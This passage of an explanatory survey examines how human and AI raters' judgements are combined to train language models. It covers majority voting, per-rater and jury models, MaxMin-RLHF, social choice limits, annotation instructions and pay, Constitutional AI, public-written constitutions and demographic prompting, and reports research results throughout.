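The simplest alternative to majority voting is to keep every rating, so that a 30% minority supplies 30% of the labels. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, this reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But a single reward model trained on those ratings still blends them into one score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They used HH-RLHF, in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless answer in others. On prompts written to trick a model into breaking its safety rules, a standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the unsafe answer higher 25% of the time. When the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its predicted range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to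 66%. The method lets a strong objection outweigh a lot of mild approval. Here the objections came from different instructions, but the method could also block a harmless answer that a few raters dislike.

A more ambitious approach is to model each rater. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, used 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled as hateful or not, with at least three labels per post. Their model processes each post in the same way for all 18 raters, then predicts each rater's label separately. The majority of these predictions matched the real majority label better than the output of a model trained directly on majority labels, scoring 59.5 against 57.3 on a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100. Training took about 22 minutes, compared with 20 for the majority-label model.

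The improvement probably came from learning each person's consistent habits, which majority labels obscure when different people rate different posts. It doesn't mean that minorities had more say, because the researchers took a majority vote at the end. The separate predictions also showed fairly well where raters would disagree, so a company could send those posts to a human moderator.

The approach needs many labels from each person. In a second dataset, on emotions, 29 of the 82 raters supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels, and the model beat the standard one on only two of six emotions. Without those raters, it was ahead on four, though the results overlapped. A company with thousands of occasional raters would have far less data on each one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a less demanding compromise that groups raters who tend to agree and models each group. Across several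 datasets, this outperformed both majority labels and a separate model for each rater.

### Choosing a jury

If a model can predict each rater's judgement, the developer can decide afterwards whose judgements count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for rating the toxicity of comments. Its user fills 12 seats by describing the jurors, for example six women and six men, half of them Black. The system then draws many juries that fit the description from the raters in its data, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median jury's verdict. It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

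The researchers trained the jury learning model on 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from a pool of 17,280 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given only each rater's groups was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for about a third of the improvement and information about individual raters for the rest. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

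Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the average share of non-White members was 2.9 times that in the original pool, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments. That figure probably overstates the effect of composition, because the researchers changed the type of model as well as the mix of people. Comparing the moderators' juries with juries that matched the original pool, using the same model for both, would separate the two effects.

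Jury learning can partly make up for unbalanced recruitment. The system does not fill seats from groups with too few raters, and a prediction for a Hispanic conservative man in this dataset was based on a group of 54 people. Minority jurors can also be outvoted. Giving a group two of the 12 seats ensures that it takes part, but its votes can change the result only when the other ten are close to the threshold.

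### Putting the worst-off group first

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. The method needs an identifier for the rater who made each comparison, but no demographic information. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward.

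To show why this might be necessary, the researchers first trained a single reward model on ratings from two groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated all the raters.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Most of the minority's loss came as soon as the other group outnumbered it two to one. With equal numbers, even a single reward model predicted both groups' choices reasonably well, presumably because the groups agreed about many answers. Recruiting or weighting the two groups equally would have fixed much of the problem in this case.

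Chakraborty and colleagues then compared trained language models with their starting model. Across three pairs of groups, models trained with a single reward model on 10:1 data won about 45% of comparisons by the minority's standards. The *MaxMin-RLHF* models won between 56% and 60%, and by the majority's standards they did about as well as the single-reward models or slightly better. Each figure comes from only 50 test requests, so it could easily be off by seven points, but the *MaxMin-RLHF* models did better by the minority's standards for all three pairs.

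The method may not be able to identify the worst-off group among real people. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score from one group's reward model would leave that model's predictions unchanged. But the group would look better off, and training would favour the other group. The rule also gives a group of ten the same claim as a group of ten thousand, whatever the ten want.

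### Approval from opposing sides

For political questions, Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley has proposed a rule he calls maximum equal approval in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025). Raters from each side of a debate say whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, given that it may include others too. The best answer is the one with the highest level of approval that all sides reach at once.

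Suppose 90% of liberals and 40% of conservatives approve of answer P, while 60% of each group approve of answer Q. In a pool that is 80% liberal, P wins on average approval by 80% to 60%. Even in a balanced pool, it wins by 65% to 60%. Stray's rule picks Q in both cases because it compares approval within each side and ignores how many people each side has. The developer needs only enough people from each side to measure its approval. A 60% approval rate measured from 50 people has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

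The rule depends on someone deciding what the sides are. The abortion debate in the United States has two familiar sides, but a debate about water rights may have five. If a small faction counts as a side, it could block every answer by refusing to approve. Approval is also a poor test of accuracy when one side is wrong about the facts. Stray accepts that the process won't always give an ideal result and defends it as a democratic default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge.

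### Giving groups different answers

All these rules are used to choose one model that suits everybody. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the model answer differently depending on the user's groups, which may overlap. Their method keeps a preferred mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' mixes. It guarantees every group at once the same worst-case limit that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population.

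They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, turning each training participant's ratings into a single simulated comparison. They then used the actual ratings of people left out of training to measure how satisfied each group would be. In a second test, a Claude model played people of various ages and backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group. A distortion of 1 means the group did as well as it would with the best single mix for its members.

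| Method | Coffee | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mixes for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Even random mix, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Same method, ignoring groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |

In the coffee test, both methods that learned from the whole population raised average satisfaction but left the worst-served group, whose tastes were unusual, less happy than random coffee would have. The researchers deliberately included some groups whose tastes differed from the average, so separate mixes may have a smaller advantage for other groups.

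Recruitment directly affects the guarantee each group gets, because the guarantee depends on how many of the group's members took part in training. For the same guarantee, a group that makes up 2% of the pool needs a pool five times as large as a group that makes up 10%. Brodkey and colleagues also require the developer to name the groups in advance and to know which ones each user belongs to. People may accept this more readily for questions about coffee than for questions about religion.

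### What voting theory can and can't settle

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should learn from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Social choice theorists have long studied whose preferences to include and how to combine them. The Borda result supports the paper's argument because it shows that developers were already using a voting rule without having chosen one.

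The theory also sets limits. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into one shared ranking can always meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the shared ranking does too.
- The shared order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

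The Borda count breaks the second condition, which is why a reworded copy of C could help B. Majority contests between pairs can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward model would score all three equally, and Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time. Rules that use ratings or random mixes avoid Arrow's theorem, but the former need comparable ratings and the latter need a model that answers the same question in different ways.

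Reward models can break even the first condition. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when a reward model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, standard training can rank one answer above another that everybody prefers. This happens because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons can put that pair in the wrong order. A good voting rule therefore guarantees little unless the reward model can represent its result.

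Raters could also manipulate the result. In the example with A, B and C, A loses to B under the Borda count even though 55% of raters prefer A. If those raters pretended to like C better than B, B's count would fall from 72.5% to 45% and A would win. Paid strangers rating alone have little reason to do this, but an organized campaign of volunteers might.

Social choice theory doesn't determine which groups should count, and several of these rules depend on that choice. Demographic groups are easy to compare with a census, but they explain little of the disagreement between raters. Grouping people by how they rate, as *MaxMin-RLHF* does, captures more of the disagreement but gives no reason to think each group deserves protection, since people who enjoy cruel jokes would also form a group.

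### When disagreement is a mistake

Some raters who disagree with the majority have misread the question or clicked the wrong button. If five raters are each independently right about a fact 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. This is the same calculation that reduced a 30% minority to 16% of the labels. Nobody can tell from the labels for a single comparison whether the vote removed a mistake or a view the rater sincerely holds.

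This is a good argument for combining several people's judgements, but a weaker one for majority voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if random errors affect every answer in the same way, standard reward training on all the individual judgements still ranks answers by their average value. In a large dataset, random mistakes mostly cancel out without a vote. A vote is more useful when the developer has only a few labels or needs one verdict per item.

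Developers can also check how much of the disagreement is random by having the same person rate the same text again. A rating based on conviction should recur, unlike a slip of the mouse. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, even after allowing for such inconsistency, more than a third of raters on average disagreed with any verdict that a comment was toxic.

But consistency doesn't make a judgement right. People who share a false belief about vaccines may repeat it every time, and a rule that protects their group would teach the model to repeat it too. On factual questions like this, a developer can check raters' answers against the evidence and discount the raters who are wrong. When a question has no right answer, the developer has to decide whose judgement should have priority.

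## How instructions, pay and AI raters limit individual judgement

A rule for combining judgements can only use the differences that raters express, and developers influence those differences before anyone rates an answer. They write the instructions, decide which raters to keep, set the pay and increasingly use a model to do the rating. A developer who controls all of this tightly could recruit raters from every country and still collect much the same labels.

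### Personal opinions or one standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinion, and their disagreement is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a standard that someone else has written, so disagreement means that a rater made a mistake or the standard is unclear. The descriptive method suits a researcher who studies attitudes to hate speech, while the prescriptive method suits a social media company that needs raters to apply its content policy. A whistleblower revealed in 2021 that Facebook's moderators used 300 pages of such guidelines. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets fall between the two methods because their creators never decided which they wanted.

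Researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What raters received | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

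Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but a short definition removed none of it. People who had only the definition apparently relied on their own views. So if we know only that a company's raters "followed guidelines", we can tell little about how free they were to use their own judgement.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of what guidelines do to differences between demographic groups. For a yes-or-no label, the variance of the judgements about a post is half the rate at which two random raters disagree. It fell from about 0.13 with the personal question to 0.03 with detailed guidelines. If two groups of equal size account for a share v of that variance, the typical gap between them on a single post is

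gap = 2 × √(v × variance)

If group membership explains 2% of the disagreement in both cases (v = 2%), the gap is about 10 percentage points when raters answer the personal question and 5 when they follow detailed guidelines. Guidelines that remove three-quarters of the disagreement would therefore only halve the gap.

The experiment did not compare demographic groups, so how guidelines would affect the gap between them is unknown. The gap could disappear if the guidelines settled the cases on which the groups differ, or it could persist because no guidelines cover every case. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate-speech labels but did not eliminate it. They recommend recruiting diverse raters even for prescriptive work.

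Detailed guidelines also make it more important who writes them. The writers set one standard for all raters, and a minority with no part in writing it can't correct it later through its ratings.

### Small changes to the task

Instructions can influence labels without anyone intending it. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) traces biases that researchers had attributed to crowdworkers to the instructions from the datasets' creators. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) found that even the order of the questions can matter. They recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts.

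| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

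The five groups of raters had a similar demographic mix, yet the share of content they labelled hate speech varied by 6.7 percentage points between layouts. STAR found a nine-point gap between members of targeted groups and outsiders. With a gap of that size, raising members' share of the raters by 20 percentage points would change the share labelled hate speech by only 1.8 points, about a quarter of the difference between the layouts.

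Kern and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labels from each layout. Agreement between the classifiers' hate speech predictions ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from randomness in training. The classifiers were also no better at predicting labels from their own layout than labels from the others, so there is little evidence that they learned different standards from different layouts. The effect on preference data could be even smaller, because a rater's general harshness applies equally to both answers being compared.

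### How much preference raters decide for themselves

For its 2022 data, Anthropic chose to "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI limited its raters' freedom when selecting them, by favouring candidates who already agreed with its researchers.

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much such raters decide for themselves. They compared raters to judges, who have discretion when legal principles conflict or don't settle a case. Suppose a user has a headache, and one answer recommends aspirin while the other recommends seeing a doctor. A principle of being helpful favours the aspirin and a principle of referring people to experts favours the doctor, so the rater has to decide which principle matters more.

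The researchers used GPT-4o to compare pairs of answers from two public datasets of human preferences about safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each of 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful", GPT-4o judged which answer followed the principle better, if either did. At least two principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured an answer or all those that did favoured the same one.

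The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate a weight for each principle from the conflicts, treating each conflict as a contest between two principles in which the rater picks the winner.

In HH-RLHF, the principles with the highest weights were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle always took priority. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had the lowest weights, which fits the purpose of this part of the dataset, which Anthropic collected to make models harmless.

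Raters also often went against the principles when the principles agreed with one another, in 28.9% of such cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a later commentary, prefers to describe them as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles. Both descriptions seem too harsh on the raters, who never saw these 21 principles and may have had good reasons that the list left out. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some answers, and the method counts those mistakes as departures by the raters.

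The study pools all the raters of a dataset, so it can't show whether women and men, or Americans and Indians, weigh the principles differently. It does show that the raters had room to do so. But little of what the raters decided carried over to the finished models. Reward models trained on HH-RLHF learned the raters' priorities fairly well, ranking only 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human raters. When the researchers then used those reward models to train language models, the language models moved no closer to the raters' priorities. The share of pairs they ranked in the opposite order went from 69% to 71% for Llama and from 39% to 44% for Mistral.

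(The researchers measured the language models' priorities by asking them to choose between two answers. A model's own writing might reflect the raters' priorities more closely.)

### Pay and quality control

Raters also have to consider what their employer wants. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several months observing and interviewing people at two companies whose workers labelled images. They found that managers passed clients' categories down to the workers, who mostly accepted them as a normal part of the job. If that is typical, a worker who thinks a category is wrong will usually apply it anyway. The study did not measure how the labels would have differed if the workers had been free to disagree.

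Managers struggle to judge the quality of preference data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that there is usually no true label to check against, because people may legitimately prefer different answers. The finished model's performance is also of little help, since it reflects many people's work and is known only late. Managers can instead check whether raters agree with one another, but filtering raters this way can remove the people a company recruited for their different views.

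Suppose 30% of a company's raters belong to a minority group, and the company tests every rater on 100 comparisons. On 80 of them, the two groups judge alike, and all raters match the majority group's answer 90% of the time. On the other 20, majority raters still match that answer 90% of the time, but minority raters match it only 30% of the time. Majority raters therefore score 90 on average, and minority raters score 78. If the company dismisses everyone who scores below 85, it loses about 4% of the majority raters and 98% of the minority raters, whose share of the pool falls from 30% to about 1%. This invented example shows how a check for carelessness can undo a company's recruitment of minority raters even when the groups agree about most of the work.

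Pay can have a similar effect without anyone being dismissed. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for crowdworkers doing content analysis. Most had little effect on accuracy, but workers did better when they had to think about how their peers would answer and their pay depended on it. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the two most effective schemes were a penalty for disagreement and the Bayesian Truth Serum. Workers in India were less accurate than workers in the United States under every scheme.

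The two leading schemes treat a minority opinion very differently. A penalty for disagreement gives raters a reason to guess what most people will say. The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards answers that are more common than raters predicted, using a score of

log(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If raters predict that 15% of people will choose answer A and 30% do, everyone who chose A scores log(0.30/0.15), or 0.69. The majority who chose B score log(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. A sincere minority can therefore earn more than the majority, as long as people underestimate how common its view is.

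Few raters would follow that formula, so Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, tested plain descriptions. They paid 1,135 crowdworkers 50 cents each to choose the main emotion in each of ten tweets, and offered everyone the same 10-cent bonus. The researchers randomly varied what they said would earn the bonus.

The wording made a significant difference for sarcastic or confusing tweets, but not for easy ones. Agreement was lowest among workers who had to "demonstrate an additional effort" and highest among those whose answers had to be both novel and in agreement with other workers'. Workers offered a bonus simply for agreeing with others did not show significantly higher agreement than the lowest group. The researchers counted a label as correct if it was the most common one for the tweet or was chosen at least half as often as that one,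 so they can't tell whether the best wording made people more perceptive or better at guessing the popular answer.

Whether extra pay improves quality depends on the task. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses for good work helped only when more effort could produce better work. Similarly, the engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment responded more to incentives when they had better data. More effort may help a rater check a fact, but it is less obvious what it would do for a rater deciding whether a joke is cruel.

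None of these experiments involved comparing a chatbot's answers. Piece rates and deadlines plausibly push raters towards quick, conventional choices, but no published experiment seems to have varied either and measured the effect on a language model's values. The claim that pay suppresses differences between groups of preference raters is therefore an inference from studies of other kinds of work.

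### When a model does the rating

AI feedback removes most of the human raters. In Constitutional AI, the best-known version, a developer writes a list of principles and a model applies them. The model criticizes and revises its own draft answers, then compares pairs of answers, and its choices replace human preferences. In Anthropic's early description of the method, the model considers one principle at a time, drawn from the list for each revision or comparison.

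This gives the people who write the list far more influence than any rater has. If a list has 75 principles and each is equally likely to come up, each principle decides 1.3% of the comparisons. Each of PRISM's 1,394 raters supplies about 0.07% on average, so one principle counts for as much as about 19 raters. Repeating an idea in two principles doubles its weight, whether or not the writers intended that.

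Anthropic has since replaced its short list with a long constitution, published in January 2026, that explains the reasons behind its guidance. Anthropic said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. The document lists a handful of people as its main writers. OpenAI publishes its own specification, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes a related method in which a model with access to the company's written safety policies grades another model's answers.

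Human raters still do some of this work, and the companies don't publish what share. But the more a developer relies on a specification, the more the makeup of the group that writes it matters. That group is small and its members discuss their drafts, so research on teams applies to them better than research on pools of strangers.

A model applying written principles still has to make judgements. Buyl and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between the answers in HH-RLHF. Where GPT-4o had judged that the relevant principles all favoured one answer, DeepSeek chose the other 16% of the time and Claude 9%. When principles conflicted, the three models had broadly similar priorities, with democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. Human raters had given more weight to principles about conspiracy theories and cruelty. So a company that replaces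 its human raters with a model also changes which principles take priority, even if the principles stay the same.

Many developers combine human and AI raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward-model project in which people, including the researchers, verified a small set of preferences that guided a language model's labelling. To check the method, the team had people and models relabel the verified set and counted how often the new labels matched the originals.

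| Who labelled the answers | Match on objective preferences | Match on subjective preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language model guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified examples for each case | 93% | 84% |

These figures are good evidence that the method improves quality on objective questions, because a model with the right tools can check facts. On subjective questions, a match of 84% means that the system reproduced the views of the few people who had verified the set, and did so more faithfully than other people did. That is useful to a team that wants its own judgement applied to millions of answers, but it excludes everyone else's judgement.

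Asking people to review a model's labels does not restore much independence either. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label texts on subjective questions, some with a model's suggestions and some without. People who saw suggestions worked no faster, but they felt more confident and tended to adopt the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. Language models also appeared to perform better when the researchers evaluated them against the assisted labels. A company could therefore recruit a diverse group of reviewers, find that they mostly approve of its model's judgements and wrongly conclude that people of all backgrounds share those judgements.

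### Letting the public write the rules

If the people who write a specification have so much influence, a developer could ask more people to help write it. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. As Sana and colleagues recount, about 1,000 US adults, broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The result was the constitution of 75 principles that Sana and colleagues later used to test their own models.

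In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues trained one model on a constitution based on public input and compared it with a similar model trained on Anthropic's own. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, though the public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the request positively where the other model refused.

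The two models still did about equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. Their answers to opinion poll questions also showed similar political leanings.

The project is evidence that changing who writes a specification can change some of a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about demographics, because it compared the public with a company. A thousand men, or a thousand people from Texas, might have produced much the same list. Anthropic's staff also chose which statements to show, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions, so the public did not write the final text alone.

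Anthropic adopted little of the public's list of principles directly. It kept its own constitution for its commercial models and, in 2024, added a principle from the list about respecting the rights of disabled people.

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI looked for places where the public disagreed with its Model Spec. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to difficult requests and explained their choices. Their rankings mostly agreed with what the Model Spec implied. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into changes to the document, many of them clarifications, but did not adopt others. For example, it rejected proposals to allow political content tailored to particular people, citing the risk of mass political persuasion, and said that allowing erotica for adults needed more work before release.

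Starting from an existing document makes it easier for a company to act on what people say, but limits what those people can change. Participants who judge requests chosen by a developer may never raise a subject that the developer overlooked. In Anthropic's project people could propose anything, but the company also decided which proposals reached its products.

### Asking a model to play the missing people

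A cheaper way to add perspectives is sociodemographic prompting, which means telling a model to answer as, say, a 45-year-old Black woman with a college degree. If the model's ratings matched those of real people who fit that description, developers could fill gaps in a rater pool without recruiting anyone.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4o and Claude rate text differently when given a rater's demographics. Some prompts described real raters from the POPQUORN dataset by gender, race, age, occupation and education. Others served as placebos, giving irrelevant details such as a star sign, a house number and a favourite colour. The demographic descriptions changed GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness on a five-point scale, but the placebos sometimes changed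 them more.

Schäfer and colleagues concluded that demographic prompts still had a more systematic effect, because the changes after placebos followed no pattern. The evidence for this is thin, since they ran each experiment once and each demographic pattern appeared in only one of the two models. For example, only Claude's politeness ratings changed more when it played older people. The researchers measured how far the ratings moved from the model's usual ones but didn't check whether they moved closer to the ratings of the people described.

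*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate 7,210 texts were. Human raters had already judged the same texts, with about six ratings per text. The study compared the spread of a model's ratings with the spread of a group's, because an average can hide disagreement within the group. If half of a group rate a comment 1 and the other half rate it 3, a model that always rates it 2 has the right average but is wrong about every member of the group.

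Their measure starts from the smallest amount of probability that would have to move, multiplied by the number of steps on the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, half of the probability has to move from 2 to 1 and half from 2 to 3, so the distance is 1. The score is

similarity = 1 − distance / 4

because 4 is the largest possible distance on a five-point scale. The model in the example scores 0.75.

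With no description of the person to answer as, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a description improved 10 of the 11 base models, which had only been pretrained. It made almost no difference on average to the 12 models that developers had already trained as assistants, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. The largest losses were in rating offensiveness. Telling these models to answer as a Black person lowered their similarity to real Black raters by 0.074, which is like moving 30% of the probability one step in the wrong direction on the rating scale. For "Black woman", the loss was 0.087.

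The next table shows why by comparing how far each group's actual average offensiveness rating was from everyone's average with how far the description moved the assistant models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
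| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as raters overall did, but the models rated them as noticeably more offensive when asked to answer as women. Black raters found the comments more offensive than raters overall did, and the models' ratings also rose when they were asked to answer as Black raters. But the ratings rose too much, and because the models already overrated offensiveness, the change took them further from Black raters' real ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the demographic descriptions activate stereotypes about who takes offence.

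Without descriptions, the models generally underrated politeness, with an average of 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people. Almost any description raised their ratings, which usually brought them closer to the group's and made descriptions seem to work better for politeness. But only 5 of the 11 descriptions moved the ratings in the direction in which the group differed from the average, about as many as would be expected by chance.

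Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but they gained no more from the descriptions than small ones did. The largest had 70 billion parameters; the leading commercial models are much larger and might do better. All the texts were in English, and each had only six ratings, so the figures for each group on any one text are rough.

To get a model to represent a group, researchers can train it on the group's own writing or describe the group to it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. Some versions of the model had been trained on Reddit forums where members of a particular group, such as Germans, answer questions. In the other approach, the researchers only told the model which group to represent. They tested ten groups on 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international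 study of beliefs, and collected 500 answers to each question.

The versions trained on a group's writing were closer to the real distribution of answers for eight of the ten groups. They often exaggerated how much people within a group disagreed, while prompting often produced the same stereotypical answer each time.

The researchers also checked whether the simulated groups' opinions went together as they do among real people. If real groups that value family highly also tend to respect authority, for example, the simulated groups should show the same link. The researchers calculated the link between every pair of questions across the ten groups, then correlated the simulated pattern with the real one. The correlation was 0.16 for prompting and 0.09 for training on the groups' writing. The patterns in two random halves of the real respondents correlated at 0.999. A simulated group can therefore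 give plausible answers to single questions without reproducing how real people's opinions go together.

These results concern groups, but GPT-4o was also only moderately successful at standing in for individual PRISM participants. A developer might still collect a few real ratings from a group, confirm that a model reproduces them and use the model for the rest. This would work only if the model's accuracy carried over to new material. In the tests by Occhipinti and colleagues, it did not carry over even from rating the politeness of emails to rating the offensiveness of comments.
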